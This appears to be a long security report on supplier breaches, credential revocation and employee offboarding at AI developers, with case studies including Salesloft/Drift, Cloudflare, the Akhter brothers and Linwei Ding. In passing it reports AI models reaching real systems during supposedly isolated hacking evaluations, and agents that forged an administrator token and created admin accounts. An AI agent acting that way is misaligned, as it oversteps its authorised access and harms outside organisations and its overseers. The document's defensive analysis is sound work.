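According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded material from its repositories. The intruder then got into Drift's AWS account and took customers' OAuth tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for AWS keys, passwords and other credentials that might open further systems.

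Google's threat researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The intruder didn't need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, because the platform accepted the stolen tokens as if Drift were using them.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Salesloft initially said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. But on 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also used tokens from Drift's email product to read a very small number of accounts. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, had not been notified that it was affected, but it checked and found one exposed email account.

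If a customer had accepted Drift's tokens only from the known set of network addresses that Drift's genuine requests came from, requests from elsewhere would have failed. The intruder used other addresses, including some belonging to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. But the intruder had also entered Drift's cloud account, and requests sent from there might have passed the check.

### One testing company and four developers

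Irregular, an Israeli company formerly called Pattern Labs, builds simulated networks where AI developers test their models' hacking abilities. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached real systems on the internet during tests that were supposed to be closed off from it.

The machines had internet access they didn't need, so their permissions were too broad. Nobody had stolen Irregular's credentials. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of what each party controlled.

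| Setting or task | Responsible, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|
| Telling the model that it had no internet access | Anthropic |
| Choosing the fictional target's name, which in one test matched a real website's | Irregular |
| Keeping the test machines off the internet | Machines in Irregular's environment were left connected through a "misunderstanding" between the companies |
| Checking for internet access before the tests | No single party named; better checks could have exposed the problem |
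| Reviewing test records or network logs | Both companies could have been more thorough |

OpenAI more directly blamed its supplier, Irregular, for a "testing environment misconfiguration" in a statement quoted in ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’ that led to Meta*. Meta said it had learned of its incident from Irregular and was still investigating, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

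Irregular called the first three developers' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". In November, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular had fixed the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). These accounts agree that a setting was wrong, but they don't explain what Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood or which of them was supposed to check the setting.

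The same-day repair presumably came on the day Irregular learned of the error, because the error had gone unnoticed for months. The earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's July account dated from April, and the company found them on 23 and 24 July. It began looking only because OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic later found another incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for at least six months. By the time of its July account, Anthropic had reached two affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

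Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it informed all four developers in late July, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July. OpenAI reported its own on 4 August, according to ComplexDiscovery. Meta followed within days, but Google didn't disclose its case until September. A developer may need time to work out what happened and contact the victims, but a long delay leaves the supplier's other customers unaware that they should check their own tests.

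Irregular also declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The company's own account, published on 14 August, did not give a total number of incidents. Computer scientist Alan Woodward criticized the company for making several compromises sound like one, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), which relays The Record's reporting. His criticism seems fair because Anthropic alone counted three victims in July, even though one wrong setting may have caused all the incidents.

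Irregular's technology chief, Omer Nevo, said the company had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*. He said it had 50 employees, which is small for a company testing models for four major developers.

Supplier concentration, the dependence of many companies on a few suppliers, spread the error across the industry in this case, but it also made the error easier to fix. Because Anthropic found the error, Irregular was able to correct the environment and warn its other customers within days. If four separate suppliers had made the same mistake, finding it at one might have done little to expose it at the others.

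### The odds with thirty suppliers

Suppose a developer has 30 suppliers, and each has an independent 3% chance of a breach in a given year. The formula used earlier for shared credentials gives the chance of at least one breach:

1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.60

The developer should therefore expect a breach at a supplier in most years, even though each supplier looks fairly safe. The 3% is an assumption chosen to show the effect, not an estimate of the real rate. The calculation also includes minor breaches, such as the loss of a few email addresses.

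The calculation treats the breaches as unrelated, which is wrong when suppliers use the same software. A malicious update to a shared library can affect all of them on the same day. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of a breach for reasons of its own, and there is a 1% chance that a shared library fails and exposes all 30. Each supplier's total risk is still about 3%, but a breach of all 30 at once is far more likely than if the breaches were unrelated.

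| How breaches happen | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance that all 30 have one |
|---|---|---|
| 3% each, all independent | About 60% | Practically zero |
| 2% each, plus a 1% shared failure | About 46% | About 1% |
| A 3% shared failure only | 3% | 3% |

Shared software makes a year without any breach more likely but the worst year much worse. In all three rows, the average is about 0.9 breached suppliers a year. A developer that looked only at this average, or at the chance of a single breach, would miss the risk of having to investigate 30 suppliers at once while replacing every credential those suppliers held.

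This has happened in other industries. In 2023, criminals exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a popular file-transfer tool, to break into hundreds of organizations. Nolan reports that the attacks affected nearly 100 million people and that extortion attempts continued for months.

The same reasoning applies to developers that share a supplier. If four developers each used a different testing company, and each company had an independent 3% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of all four companies having a breach that year would be less than one in a million. If all four developers used the same company, the chance of a breach exposing all of them would be 3%, assuming any breach there exposed every client.

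### Questionnaires and certificates

Before signing a contract, a customer often sends the supplier a security questionnaire, which might cover whether employees log in with a second factor or whether the company scans its software for malicious code. Questionnaires take little effort and can rule out a careless supplier, but in some of these cases an honest answer would have been falsely reassuring. LiteLLM did scan its code, and the attackers got in through the scanner. If Anthropic had asked Irregular whether its test machines were cut off from the internet, Irregular would probably have said yes, since neither company knew about the error.

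More specific questions would have been more useful. Asking which credentials the scanner could read might have exposed LiteLLM's mistake. A Salesloft customer could have asked who held personal access tokens for GitHub, which work much like API keys. The intruder used such tokens, and Salesloft stopped using them for access after the breach. However, a supplier with hundreds of customers may refuse to answer long lists of detailed questions, and the customer needs someone who understands the answers.

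Certificates and audit reports save some of this work, because an independent auditor examines the supplier once for all its customers. They are good evidence that the supplier has written policies and that the auditor found people following them. But an audit usually samples controls and isn't designed to find intruders. The intruder first got into Salesloft's systems in March 2025 and began using the stolen tokens more than four months later, in August. A yearly audit might not have fallen within that period. A certificate for Mercor would not necessarily have covered LiteLLM, and one for LiteLLM might not have covered Trivy.

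### Contract terms

Contracts can shorten the time before a customer learns about a break-in at a supplier, though they can't prevent the break-in. If Mixpanel had promised to deliver a list of affected users within three days of discovering a theft, OpenAI could have warned those users almost two weeks earlier. A supplier may not know within three days what an intruder took, so the contract could require a partial list first and corrections later.

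The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes a contract term that suits the Irregular case well. If a testing company discovers months later that an environment was set up wrongly, each customer should be able to learn whether its own tests used that setup. The testing company would have to record the configuration of every test when it runs. This takes some storage and discipline, but it would let the company answer customers without reconstructing old tests from memory.

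A contract can also name the person who must confirm each safety setting. If Anthropic and Irregular's contract had included one line saying who would verify that internet access was off, they might have discovered the misunderstanding before the first test.

Financial penalties are less useful for protecting an AI developer's most valuable information. Mercor could compensate a customer for the cost of an investigation, but it couldn't take back a training method that a rival had learned. Developers could also demand that suppliers list the software they use and pin its versions. With such lists, Mercor's customers could have asked about LiteLLM on the day of the attack. But a supplier that pins its software and never updates it also misses security fixes. Dholakia and Jaff plan to wait for a set period before adopting new versions. Even a one-day wait would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM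 releases.

### Sending less and isolating the rest

Data minimization means giving a supplier only the information it needs and deleting it when the work is done. It would have made the most difference in the Mixpanel case. An analytics company can usually count visits using a random number for each user, and OpenAI could have kept to itself the list linking those numbers to names and email addresses. An intruder would then have obtained browser details and rough locations, which are much less useful for phishing. The drawback is that OpenAI's staff would have had to look up users' names separately.

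Minimization would have reduced the damage from the Drift breach too. Employees and customers did not need to put working passwords and cloud keys in support records, and without those the intruder would have found little to use. Drift's customers could also have limited it to the records its chat agent needed.

Minimization is harder to apply at Mercor, because experts can't write training examples without knowing what the developer wants. A developer could still split a project among suppliers so that none sees the whole plan, and require each to delete finished work. But splitting the work takes more staff time and adds suppliers, each of which could be breached. Minimization would have done little in the Irregular case, because the harm came from what the test machines could reach, not from data they held.

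Technical isolation addresses that problem. The test machines should have had no route to the internet unless someone deliberately opened one. Before each test, a program could try to reach an outside address from those machines and cancel the test if it connects. This check takes seconds and doesn't depend on anyone's understanding of the contract. Some tests need internet access to be realistic, and Anthropic wants a wider discussion of how to weigh that benefit against the risk. In those tests, the developer could allow access only to the addresses the task requires and monitor the traffic while the model works.

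Isolation could also have stopped the LiteLLM attack at its source. LiteLLM has since begun running its tests, security scans and publishing steps in separate environments, and is replacing its permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones. A malicious scanner could still read the code it scans, but its environment would contain no publishing credentials.

The Drift case offers some evidence that isolation can work. Mandiant, Google's security investigation company, confirmed that Salesloft had kept Drift's systems separate from its main sales product. In the main product, it found only limited reconnaissance by the intruder who had broken into Drift and taken its customers' tokens.

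## Revoking access, and why it is often incomplete

Revoking Drift's Salesforce tokens in August 2025 did not revoke the tokens Drift held for customers' email, which were separate credentials for a different service. A similar problem arises when a person leaves a company. Revocation is complete only when every system refuses every request that depends on the person's former access. Disabling their account is one step towards that, but companies can easily mistake it for complete revocation.

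### What a disabled account leaves working

If an engineer leaves an AI developer and an administrator disables her login account, she can no longer log in with it. Whether her other access ends depends on how each system checks requests.

| What Marta has | Why it may outlast her account | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| An open session | The website checked her login this morning and now looks only at the cookie | Ending her sessions on the server |
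| An API key | The issuer checks the key against its own records, which may not show that she has left | Cancelling the key with the issuer |
| An OAuth grant | An outside application has its own tokens | Revoking the grant, including the longer-lived token |
| An SSH key | Each server may have its own list of accepted keys | Removing her key from every server |
| A shared password | The whole team uses it | Changing it for everyone |
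| Copies of files | She can open them without asking any company system | Nothing the company can do on its own systems |

Engineers usually control servers from their own computers through SSH. An engineer's laptop holds a private key, and each server they use stores the matching public key in a file. On a typical Linux server, locking an account's password doesn't block logins with an SSH key. Removing the public key blocks new logins with that key, but existing connections stay open because the server checks the key only when a connection begins. An administrator has to close those connections separately.

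Marta may also have created access that isn't in her name, such as a service account for a nightly test or a guest invitation for a collaborator.

### Tokens that the issuer can't recall

How quickly a company can revoke a token depends on the token's design. An opaque token is a random string that the server looks up in a table to find out whose it is. Deleting the table entry revokes the token at once.

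A self-contained token includes the user's name and permissions, an expiry time and a signature made with the issuer's signing key. The service that receives it verifies the signature with a matching public key, checks the expiry time and accepts or rejects the token without contacting the issuer. This is fast, and it works even when the issuer's server is down. But the issuer has no table entry to delete and can't alter copies already in use. If Marta receives a one-hour token at 13:50 and her employer disables her account at 14:00, the token still works until 14:50.

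To end it sooner, every service has to check a list of revoked tokens each time someone presents one. The list can stay short, because a token can come off it after expiring. Services often keep a local copy of the list and update it every few minutes, so a revoked token works for a little longer:

remaining access = the shorter of (time until the token expires) and (time until the service updates its list)

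If services fetch the list of revoked tokens every five minutes, Marta's 50 minutes shrink to five at most. The company must also decide what a service should do when it can't reach the list. If the service refuses all tokens, a fault in the list stops everyone's work. If it accepts them, an intruder who can block the connection can keep using a revoked token.

Tokens that expire after five minutes achieve much the same without a list, but a program then has to renew its token 288 times a day instead of 24. With either method, the company must also cancel any refresh token Marta has.

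Revoking tokens does not stop someone who has copied the key used to sign them. A revocation list contains the identifiers of tokens the company knows about, and the thief can make a token with a new identifier. Some systems reject all of a user's tokens issued before a certain time, but the thief can put a later issue time on a forged token.

When a signing key is stolen, the company has to replace it and make every service stop accepting the old one. In a planned rotation, services accept both keys for a while so that existing tokens can expire. After a theft, the company has to skip this overlap because the thief could use it to forge tokens, so everyone with a genuine token must log in again. Any service that still has the old public key cached will accept forged tokens until it updates. At OpenAI in July 2026, agents used a stolen signing key to make a working administrator token before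 the company knew about the theft.

### Offboarding an employee

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, written mainly for federal agencies. Two of its controls deal directly with departures: AC-2, on managing accounts, and PS-4, on ending someone's employment. Applied to Marta, they lead to roughly this sequence:

1. The personnel office tells the people who manage accounts that Marta is leaving, and when. AC-2 also requires notice when someone changes jobs within the organization or no longer needs a system.
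2. The account managers list everything she can use, including keys and service accounts she created. They can do this quickly only if someone kept records when issuing them.
3. A colleague takes over her files and automated jobs. PS-4 requires the organization to keep access to information the leaver controlled.
4. At the agreed time, administrators disable her access and end her open sessions.
5. They revoke her credentials. PS-4 lists this separately from disabling access, for the reasons in the table above.
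6. They change shared passwords she knew, which AC-2 covers.
7. Someone collects her laptop, hardware keys and badge, and reminds her in an exit interview of her continuing duties.
8. Later, a regular review of accounts under AC-2 gives the company another chance to find anything it missed.

The order matters most when the company is dismissing someone. NIST's guidance on PS-4 notes that organizations may disable the person's accounts before telling her. Each organization sets its own time limits under both controls, so a company could allow itself a week and still comply.

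### Offboarding a vendor

A developer has to revoke vendor access both when one worker leaves while the contract continues and when the whole contract ends.

Another NIST control, PS-7, requires outside providers, such as the labelling firm that employs Ines, to report a worker's departure within a set time. To guard against missed reports, the developer can make access expire by default. Ines's access ends every 30 days unless a named manager at the labelling firm confirms that she still needs it. If the manager forgets, Ines loses access and will report the problem, whereas nobody may notice a credential that still works after she has left. The drawback is that the manager has to do this every month and, when busy, may confirm the whole list without reading it.

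When the contract ends, the developer has to close the workers' accounts and also revoke the firm's API keys, OAuth grants and service accounts, close any network connection between the two companies, and remove the firm's staff from shared chat channels and code repositories. If workers sign in through the firm's own login system, the developer must also stop accepting logins from that system. It then asks the firm to delete the project's data and confirm the deletion in writing. Backups may take months to expire, and the developer usually can't verify the deletion.

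### Forty systems and one leaver in three

Even careful administrators miss things when there are many accounts to close. Take a company with 40 separately managed systems, where each administrator closes a leaver's access correctly 99% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one system stays open is:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

About one in three departing employees would keep some live access. Reducing that to one in a hundred would require each administrator to make no more than about one mistake in 4,000 closures. Training people to be that reliable is much harder than reducing the number of closures each departure requires.

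With central login, often called single sign-on, each system sends users to one login service, which checks their identity and sends back a signed confirmation. Disabling Marta's account there prevents new logins to every connected system.

| Arrangement | Separate closures | Chance that something stays open |
|---|---|---|
| 40 separate systems | 40 | About 33% |
| 36 systems behind central login, 4 separate | 5 | About 5% |
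| All 40 behind central login | 1 | 1% |

Closing a person's central account may not end their access to the systems behind it. A system they have already logged in to may keep their session open for weeks. Some login services can tell connected systems to disable an account or end its sessions, but not every system supports this. Administrators often keep a few local accounts in case the login service fails, and API keys and SSH keys may bypass that service entirely.

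Mistakes are also less independent than the formula assumes. If the personnel office forgets to report that Marta has left, she keeps access to all 40 systems. With central login, the single mistake left in the last row would also leave her with access to all 40.

A company can catch some of these mistakes with little effort by comparing its list of leavers with its login records every day and flagging any successful use of a leaver's account or key after the departure date. This would raise very few false alarms. The check misses access that nobody has used and credentials that the records don't link to the leaver.

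### Four credentials that Cloudflare missed

Central login also gives intruders a single supplier to attack. Okta sells central login, and one of its customers was Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites. On 18 October 2023 Cloudflare discovered an attack on its systems and traced it to a break-in at Okta. Two days later, Cloudflare (2023) announced that its rapid response had kept the attack from affecting its systems or customers' information.

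The intruder had obtained a set of Cloudflare's credentials through Okta. Cloudflare meant to rotate all of them but missed four out of thousands: one access token and three service accounts. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that staff mistakenly believed these four were unused. But that belief was a reason to cancel them immediately, because cancelling an unused credential interrupts nothing. If the credentials were in use after all, a program would have broken and staff would have discovered their mistake.

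The intruder began trying the credentials on 14 November, almost four weeks after Cloudflare discovered the attack, and reached its internal wiki and bug database the next day. A project-tracking application's service account had administrator rights in the bug database. On 16 November the intruder used it to create an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, as a backup in case Cloudflare removed the service account. The records the intruder opened included tickets about rotating secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta break-in.

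On 22 November the intruder installed remote-control software on the server. The next day, the intruder added the service account to an administrator group, and an automated alert reached Cloudflare's security team two minutes later, at 16:00. Staff disabled the service account at 16:35 and the invented employee's account at 17:23. The remote-control software stayed on the server until 11:59 on 24 November, and the intruder's last known activity was at 10:44 that day, about 18 hours after staff disabled the first account.

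A company that revokes only the stolen credential may leave in place anything the intruder created with it. OpenAI had the same problem in July 2026, when it had to remove administrator accounts that its agents had created.

The intruder did limited damage with the four credentials. According to Prince and colleagues, hardware keys and network barriers kept the intruder out of customer data and Cloudflare's global network. The intruder viewed 120 code repositories and copied 76 of them to the server, and Cloudflare assumed that those 76 had been taken outside the company. This is the company's own account, though the security firm CrowdStrike examined the incident separately and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

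The cleanup took far more work than a complete rotation in October would have. Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems, and reinstalled and restarted every machine in its global network. A large part of its technical staff worked on this from 27 November to 5 January. The company also returned equipment from a new data center in Brazil to the manufacturers for inspection, then replaced it although they found nothing.

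### One twin locked out, the other still connected

A dismissal in February 2025 shows how much damage a former employee can do within an hour if the employer misses one account when revoking access. Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a Washington contractor that supplied software to more than 45 US government agencies and stored data for some of them. Sims's *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* identifies the company as Opexus. Opexus dismissed both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February after discovering that Sohaib had a felony conviction.

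The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) sets out the prosecutors' version minute by minute:

| Time, 18 February | What the indictment alleges |
|---|---|
| About 4:50 p.m. | The company has dismissed the brothers and disabled Sohaib's network connection and Windows account |
| About 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb gets in and tells his brother that he is still connected |
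| About 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb locks other users out of an agency's database and deletes it |
| By 5:52 p.m. | He has deleted about 96 databases |
| 6:22 to 6:28 p.m. | He copies about 1,805 files from his work laptop to a USB drive |

That averages one database every 35 seconds. A company that took an hour to revoke a dismissed administrator's access would have been too late to protect any of them.

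Sims writes that Opexus forgot about Muneeb, but the indictment doesn't explain why he could still get in. If nobody disabled his account, the company needed a better checklist. If somebody disabled it while he was connected, the company also needed to end existing connections. In either case, closing both brothers' access before the meeting would have solved the problem, and requiring a second person to approve database deletions would have limited the damage if their access stayed open.

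The courts have since confirmed the main events, but not every time in the table. Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. Sims reports that he has since tried to withdraw the plea. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms. The US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, which draws on court records and trial evidence, puts the number of deleted databases at about 96 and gives 9 September as Sohaib's sentencing date. The department's case page, last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026 but does not say which brother it is for.

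### What people have already copied

The files on the USB drive came from a laptop that Muneeb still had, so disabling his account wouldn't have protected them. The indictment also alleges that he had transferred about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network. They belonged to members of the public who had registered on a government complaints website. Prosecutors say he got into victims' email accounts hundreds of times, apparently because many people had used the same password elsewhere. They also allege that he used or tried to use victims' airline, hotel and bank accounts until December 2025, almost ten months after his dismissal. Only the victims and the services they used, not his former employer, could revoke his access to those accounts.

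Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, joined the company in 2019 and had legitimate access to confidential material about the chips, networks and software in its AI supercomputers. Prosecutors said that he uploaded files to a personal account on Google's cloud service between May 2022 and May 2023, then downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he downloaded them less than two weeks before he left the company. Closing his employee account on his last day could not have prevented the uploads, which had ended months earlier.

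Google had software for detecting such copying. Prosecutors alleged that Ding avoided detection by first changing the files' format on his work laptop (TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*). His lawyers argued that the documents didn't meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that the prosecution was turning Google's employee rules into criminal law (Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026)).

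In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required proof that he intended the theft to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, but the trade secret convictions stand. The judge found too little evidence that Ding "knew or intended" such a benefit at the time of the uploads, in a passage quoted by Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

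On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The judge's order called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). If that description is fair, it reflects poorly on the controls, since the copying went on for nearly a year.

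xAI makes a similar complaint about Xuechen Li, an engineer who worked on Grok. In a lawsuit it filed in a California federal court in August 2025, the company alleges that he copied confidential files to his own storage shortly before he resigned to join OpenAI. Early in September the court issued a temporary order that restricted his work on generative AI and required him to give up devices and accounts so that xAI's material could be found and removed. Such an order holds matters in place while a case proceeds, and it did not decide whether the allegations were true.

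A court order can reach copies that revocation can't, but only if the company knows about them and the former employee reveals where they all are. A company has to protect its files while an employee still works there, by limiting what she can download and looking into unusual transfers when they happen.

### Has a former worker used access that should have ended?

There appears to be no public case of someone leaving a frontier AI developer and then using access that the company should already have closed. Ding uploaded Google's files while he worked there, and xAI's allegation against Li also concerns copying before he left. Accounts disagree on whether the contractor in the Mythos Preview case was a former worker. Jasmine Wang says she still had access to an executive's inbox after she no longer needed it, but she was an OpenAI employee at the time.

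The lack of public cases is weak evidence that former staff don't use access that was never revoked. The Akhter brothers deleted government databases, which their employer was almost certain to notice. A former researcher who only read design documents through a forgotten account would cause no outage, and a company that found out might not disclose it.

### What fast revocation costs

If a training run reads its data through a key that an employee created, revoking the key on her last day could stop the run. Administrators can check recent logs for programs that use the key, then disable it for a few days before deleting it, so that they can restore it if something breaks. They may not have time for this during a break-in. Companies can prepare by practicing key rotation when nothing is wrong, which reveals forgotten connections while the people who built them are still around to repair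 them.

Some people will also lose access by mistake. If a company has 5,000 accounts, and its software wrongly suspends each one once in 10,000 days on average, somebody will be locked out about every two days. Most will lose an hour of work, but locking out an engineer during an emergency could make it worse. The company therefore needs a quick way to restore access, and intruders will try to use it by calling the help desk and pretending to be a locked-out employee. A suspension can also be unfair. An employee who has just reported a safety problem may lose the records that support her claims, so the company should preserve her files and have someone outside her management chain review the suspension.

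Cutting off access as soon as employees resign would give them less opportunity to copy files during the notice period. It would also make it harder for them to hand over their work, and colleagues who saw this happen would learn to hide their own plans to leave until the last moment. Ding allegedly made his uploads many months before he left, so this rule alone would not have stopped most of them.

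Revoking access quickly can destroy evidence or alert the intruder. Deleting an account may delete its mailbox and history, and switching off a server erases whatever was in its memory. An intruder who notices that one credential has stopped working may switch to another that investigators haven't found, so investigators sometimes watch for a short time, identify every way in and close them all together. Waiting can be sensible if the intruder can only read an internal wiki, but it would be reckless if they could delete databases or copy model weights.

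Disabling an account instead of deleting it avoids part of this conflict, as does sending logs to a separate system that the account's holder can't change. Laptops are harder. According to the indictment, a co-conspirator wiped both Akhter brothers' work laptops three days after the dismissal by reinstalling the operating system. A company can remotely lock a missing laptop that is online, but erasing it to protect the files would also destroy the evidence on it.

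## How much of the risk these failures explain

In most of the incidents described so far, somebody had access that was too broad, lasted too long or went unwatched. That suggests an argument about where AI developers should put their effort:

1. Most intrusions use valid credentials or come through third parties.
2. AI developers run much the same systems as other companies.
3. Basic access control, meaning prompt revocation, narrow permissions, second factors and careful offboarding, would therefore remove much of their risk.

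### How intruders got in during 2025

Two yearly reports can be used to test the claim about intrusions in general. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon, a US telecommunications company, gets its data from public disclosures and almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers. It counts an incident as a breach only if data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorized.

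Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers 2025 and draws on more than 500,000 hours of the company's own investigations. Its figures for how intruders got in include only cases where investigators could identify the route. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its investigations, so many of its cases might not qualify as breaches under Verizon's definition.

| Measure | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases |
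|---|---|---|---|
| Way in: software flaw | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Way in: stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |
| Way in: phishing | 16% | 6% (email only) | 15% (email only) |
| Way in: live deception, often by phone | 6% | 11% | 23% |
| Way in: third party | – | 5% | 17% |
| Way in: insider | Left out | 6% | 14% |
| Credentials misused at any point | 39% | – | – |
| Third party involved in any way | 48% | – | – |

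Both companies found that software flaws were the most common way in, so the claim that most intrusions start with a valid login is wrong. It had more support a year earlier, when credential abuse topped Verizon's list at 22%. Part of the drop to 13% comes from a new category for live deception, which includes some cases Verizon would previously have counted as credential abuse. Without that category, the figure would have been 16%.

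Credentials matter more once an intruder is inside. Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches, more than any other method. An intruder who gets in through a software flaw may still need a password or key to reach anything valuable, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

The third-party figures, 48% and 5%, measure different things. Mandiant's 5% includes only cases where the intruder used one organization's accounts or systems to get into another. Verizon's 48% also includes data stolen from a supplier that was storing it, and break-ins through flaws in a supplier's software. Verizon says most of the exploited flaws in its data fall into this last group. If that group includes more than half of the 31% of breaches that involved exploited flaws, suppliers' access and storage account for at most about a third of all breaches.

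The two companies would also record the same intrusion differently. A caller might persuade a help desk to reset an employee's password, log in with it and copy files that the employer stores with a cloud supplier. Mandiant would list this intrusion once, under voice phishing. Verizon would list the entry method as live deception, and could count the case again under credential abuse and third-party involvement. Verizon also collects data in bulk on large extortion campaigns, so a break-in at one supplier may add hundreds of victims to its total, while Mandiant sees only the victims that hire it.

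Because of these overlaps, Verizon's 39% and 48% can't be added together. With flaws in suppliers' software left out, the share of breaches that involved credentials, a supplier or both could be anywhere from 39% to a little over 70%, so the published totals don't show whether it was a majority.

The cloud cases support the argument much better. Attackers got in through stolen credentials, third parties or insiders in 47% of them, compared with 20% of all Mandiant's cases. Another 38% began with phishing by phone or email, which often aims to obtain a login. AI developers do much of their work on cloud computers, so the cloud cases are probably the closer comparison.

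### What is different about an AI developer

AI developers use the same code-hosting sites, chat tools and cloud services as other technology companies, and their keys leak in the same ways. Mandiant investigated more incidents at high-tech companies in 2025 than in any other sector, and found attackers stealing credentials for AI applications and targeting companies that develop AI.

However, an AI developer has a few files that are worth far more than anything most companies own. Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, featured in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied. A ransomware gang can make money from almost any company, so modest defenses may be enough to make it pick another victim, but a government that wants a particular model's weights has no easier victim to turn to.

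State-backed attackers are a minority in general breach data. Verizon linked them to nearly 15% of breaches by outsiders. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers it observed in 2025, up from 8%. The share is probably higher at a frontier AI developer, though neither Verizon nor Mandiant publishes a figure for such companies. Gekker and colleagues argue that AI developers face threats from states that no company can handle alone.

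How much basic access control can achieve depends on the mix of attackers. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that it stops 80% of opportunistic attacks but only 20% of state-backed ones, and that a successful state-backed attack does ten times as much damage.

| State-backed share of attacks | Attacks stopped | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 71% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |

The controls are identical in both rows. A developer that counted only blocked attacks would think them much more effective than they are.

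Access control matters more for research systems than for ordinary office systems. Teams constantly start new experiments, each with its own machines, data and permissions, so a list of who needs what soon goes out of date. AI agents add many more credential holders. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that models meant to automate AI research will need extensive access to code, training systems and computing power.

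Basic controls can also be hard to apply. Verizon's data on suppliers' cloud systems showed that it took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions. Fixing missing or badly configured second factors took about a month. Verizon considers it almost impossible for companies to make informed decisions about least privilege in the time they normally have, because cloud services offer so many separate permissions. If that is true of ordinary companies, those decisions will be even harder for a research cluster that changes every week.

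### Silent thefts, unknown flaws and recruited insiders

Known incidents may be a misleading sample of all incidents. Researchers who find a leaked key often publicize it, and extortion groups announce their own thefts. Of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, victims discovered 52% themselves, outsiders alerted them to 34%, and attackers revealed the other 14%, usually with a ransom note. Spies have no reason to announce a theft, and espionage cases went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for all cases. Those figures include only intrusions that somebody eventually found.

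Outsiders are more likely to hear about a careless leak than about successful spying, so public reports can overstate the share of incidents that involve leaked keys. Suppose AI developers suffer ten leaked-key incidents and ten state-backed intrusions, and that half of the leaks but only one in 20 of the intrusions become public. On average, the public would hear of five leaks and half an intrusion, so leaked keys would account for 91% of known incidents but 50% of actual ones. The bias can also run the other way, because a company that finds a former contractor still using an old account may close the account without disclosing the incident.

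State-backed attackers can also get in without logging in. Mandiant reports that the flaws it saw exploited most often in 2025 were zero-days, which attackers use before the software's maker has released a fix, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Offboarding and key rotation would not have kept out the groups that exploited the SAP flaw. At least four probably did so before the fix came out, and six more did so afterwards.

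Access control can still limit what such intruders do next. Mandiant describes an espionage group linked to China that hid on devices unable to run security monitoring software. The group then used valid credentials, probably captured on one of those devices, to reach servers that hosted login services and stores of secrets. Credentials with narrower access might have stopped it there. Once an intruder controls a login service, though, revoking individual credentials is unlikely to be enough.

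Insiders are even harder to stop, because they use credentials the company gave them. Most of the insiders Mandiant identified were North Korean IT workers who got jobs under false or stolen identities. Mandiant also found criminals bribing contractors for access. Linwei Ding was a genuine Google employee when he copied the company's files.

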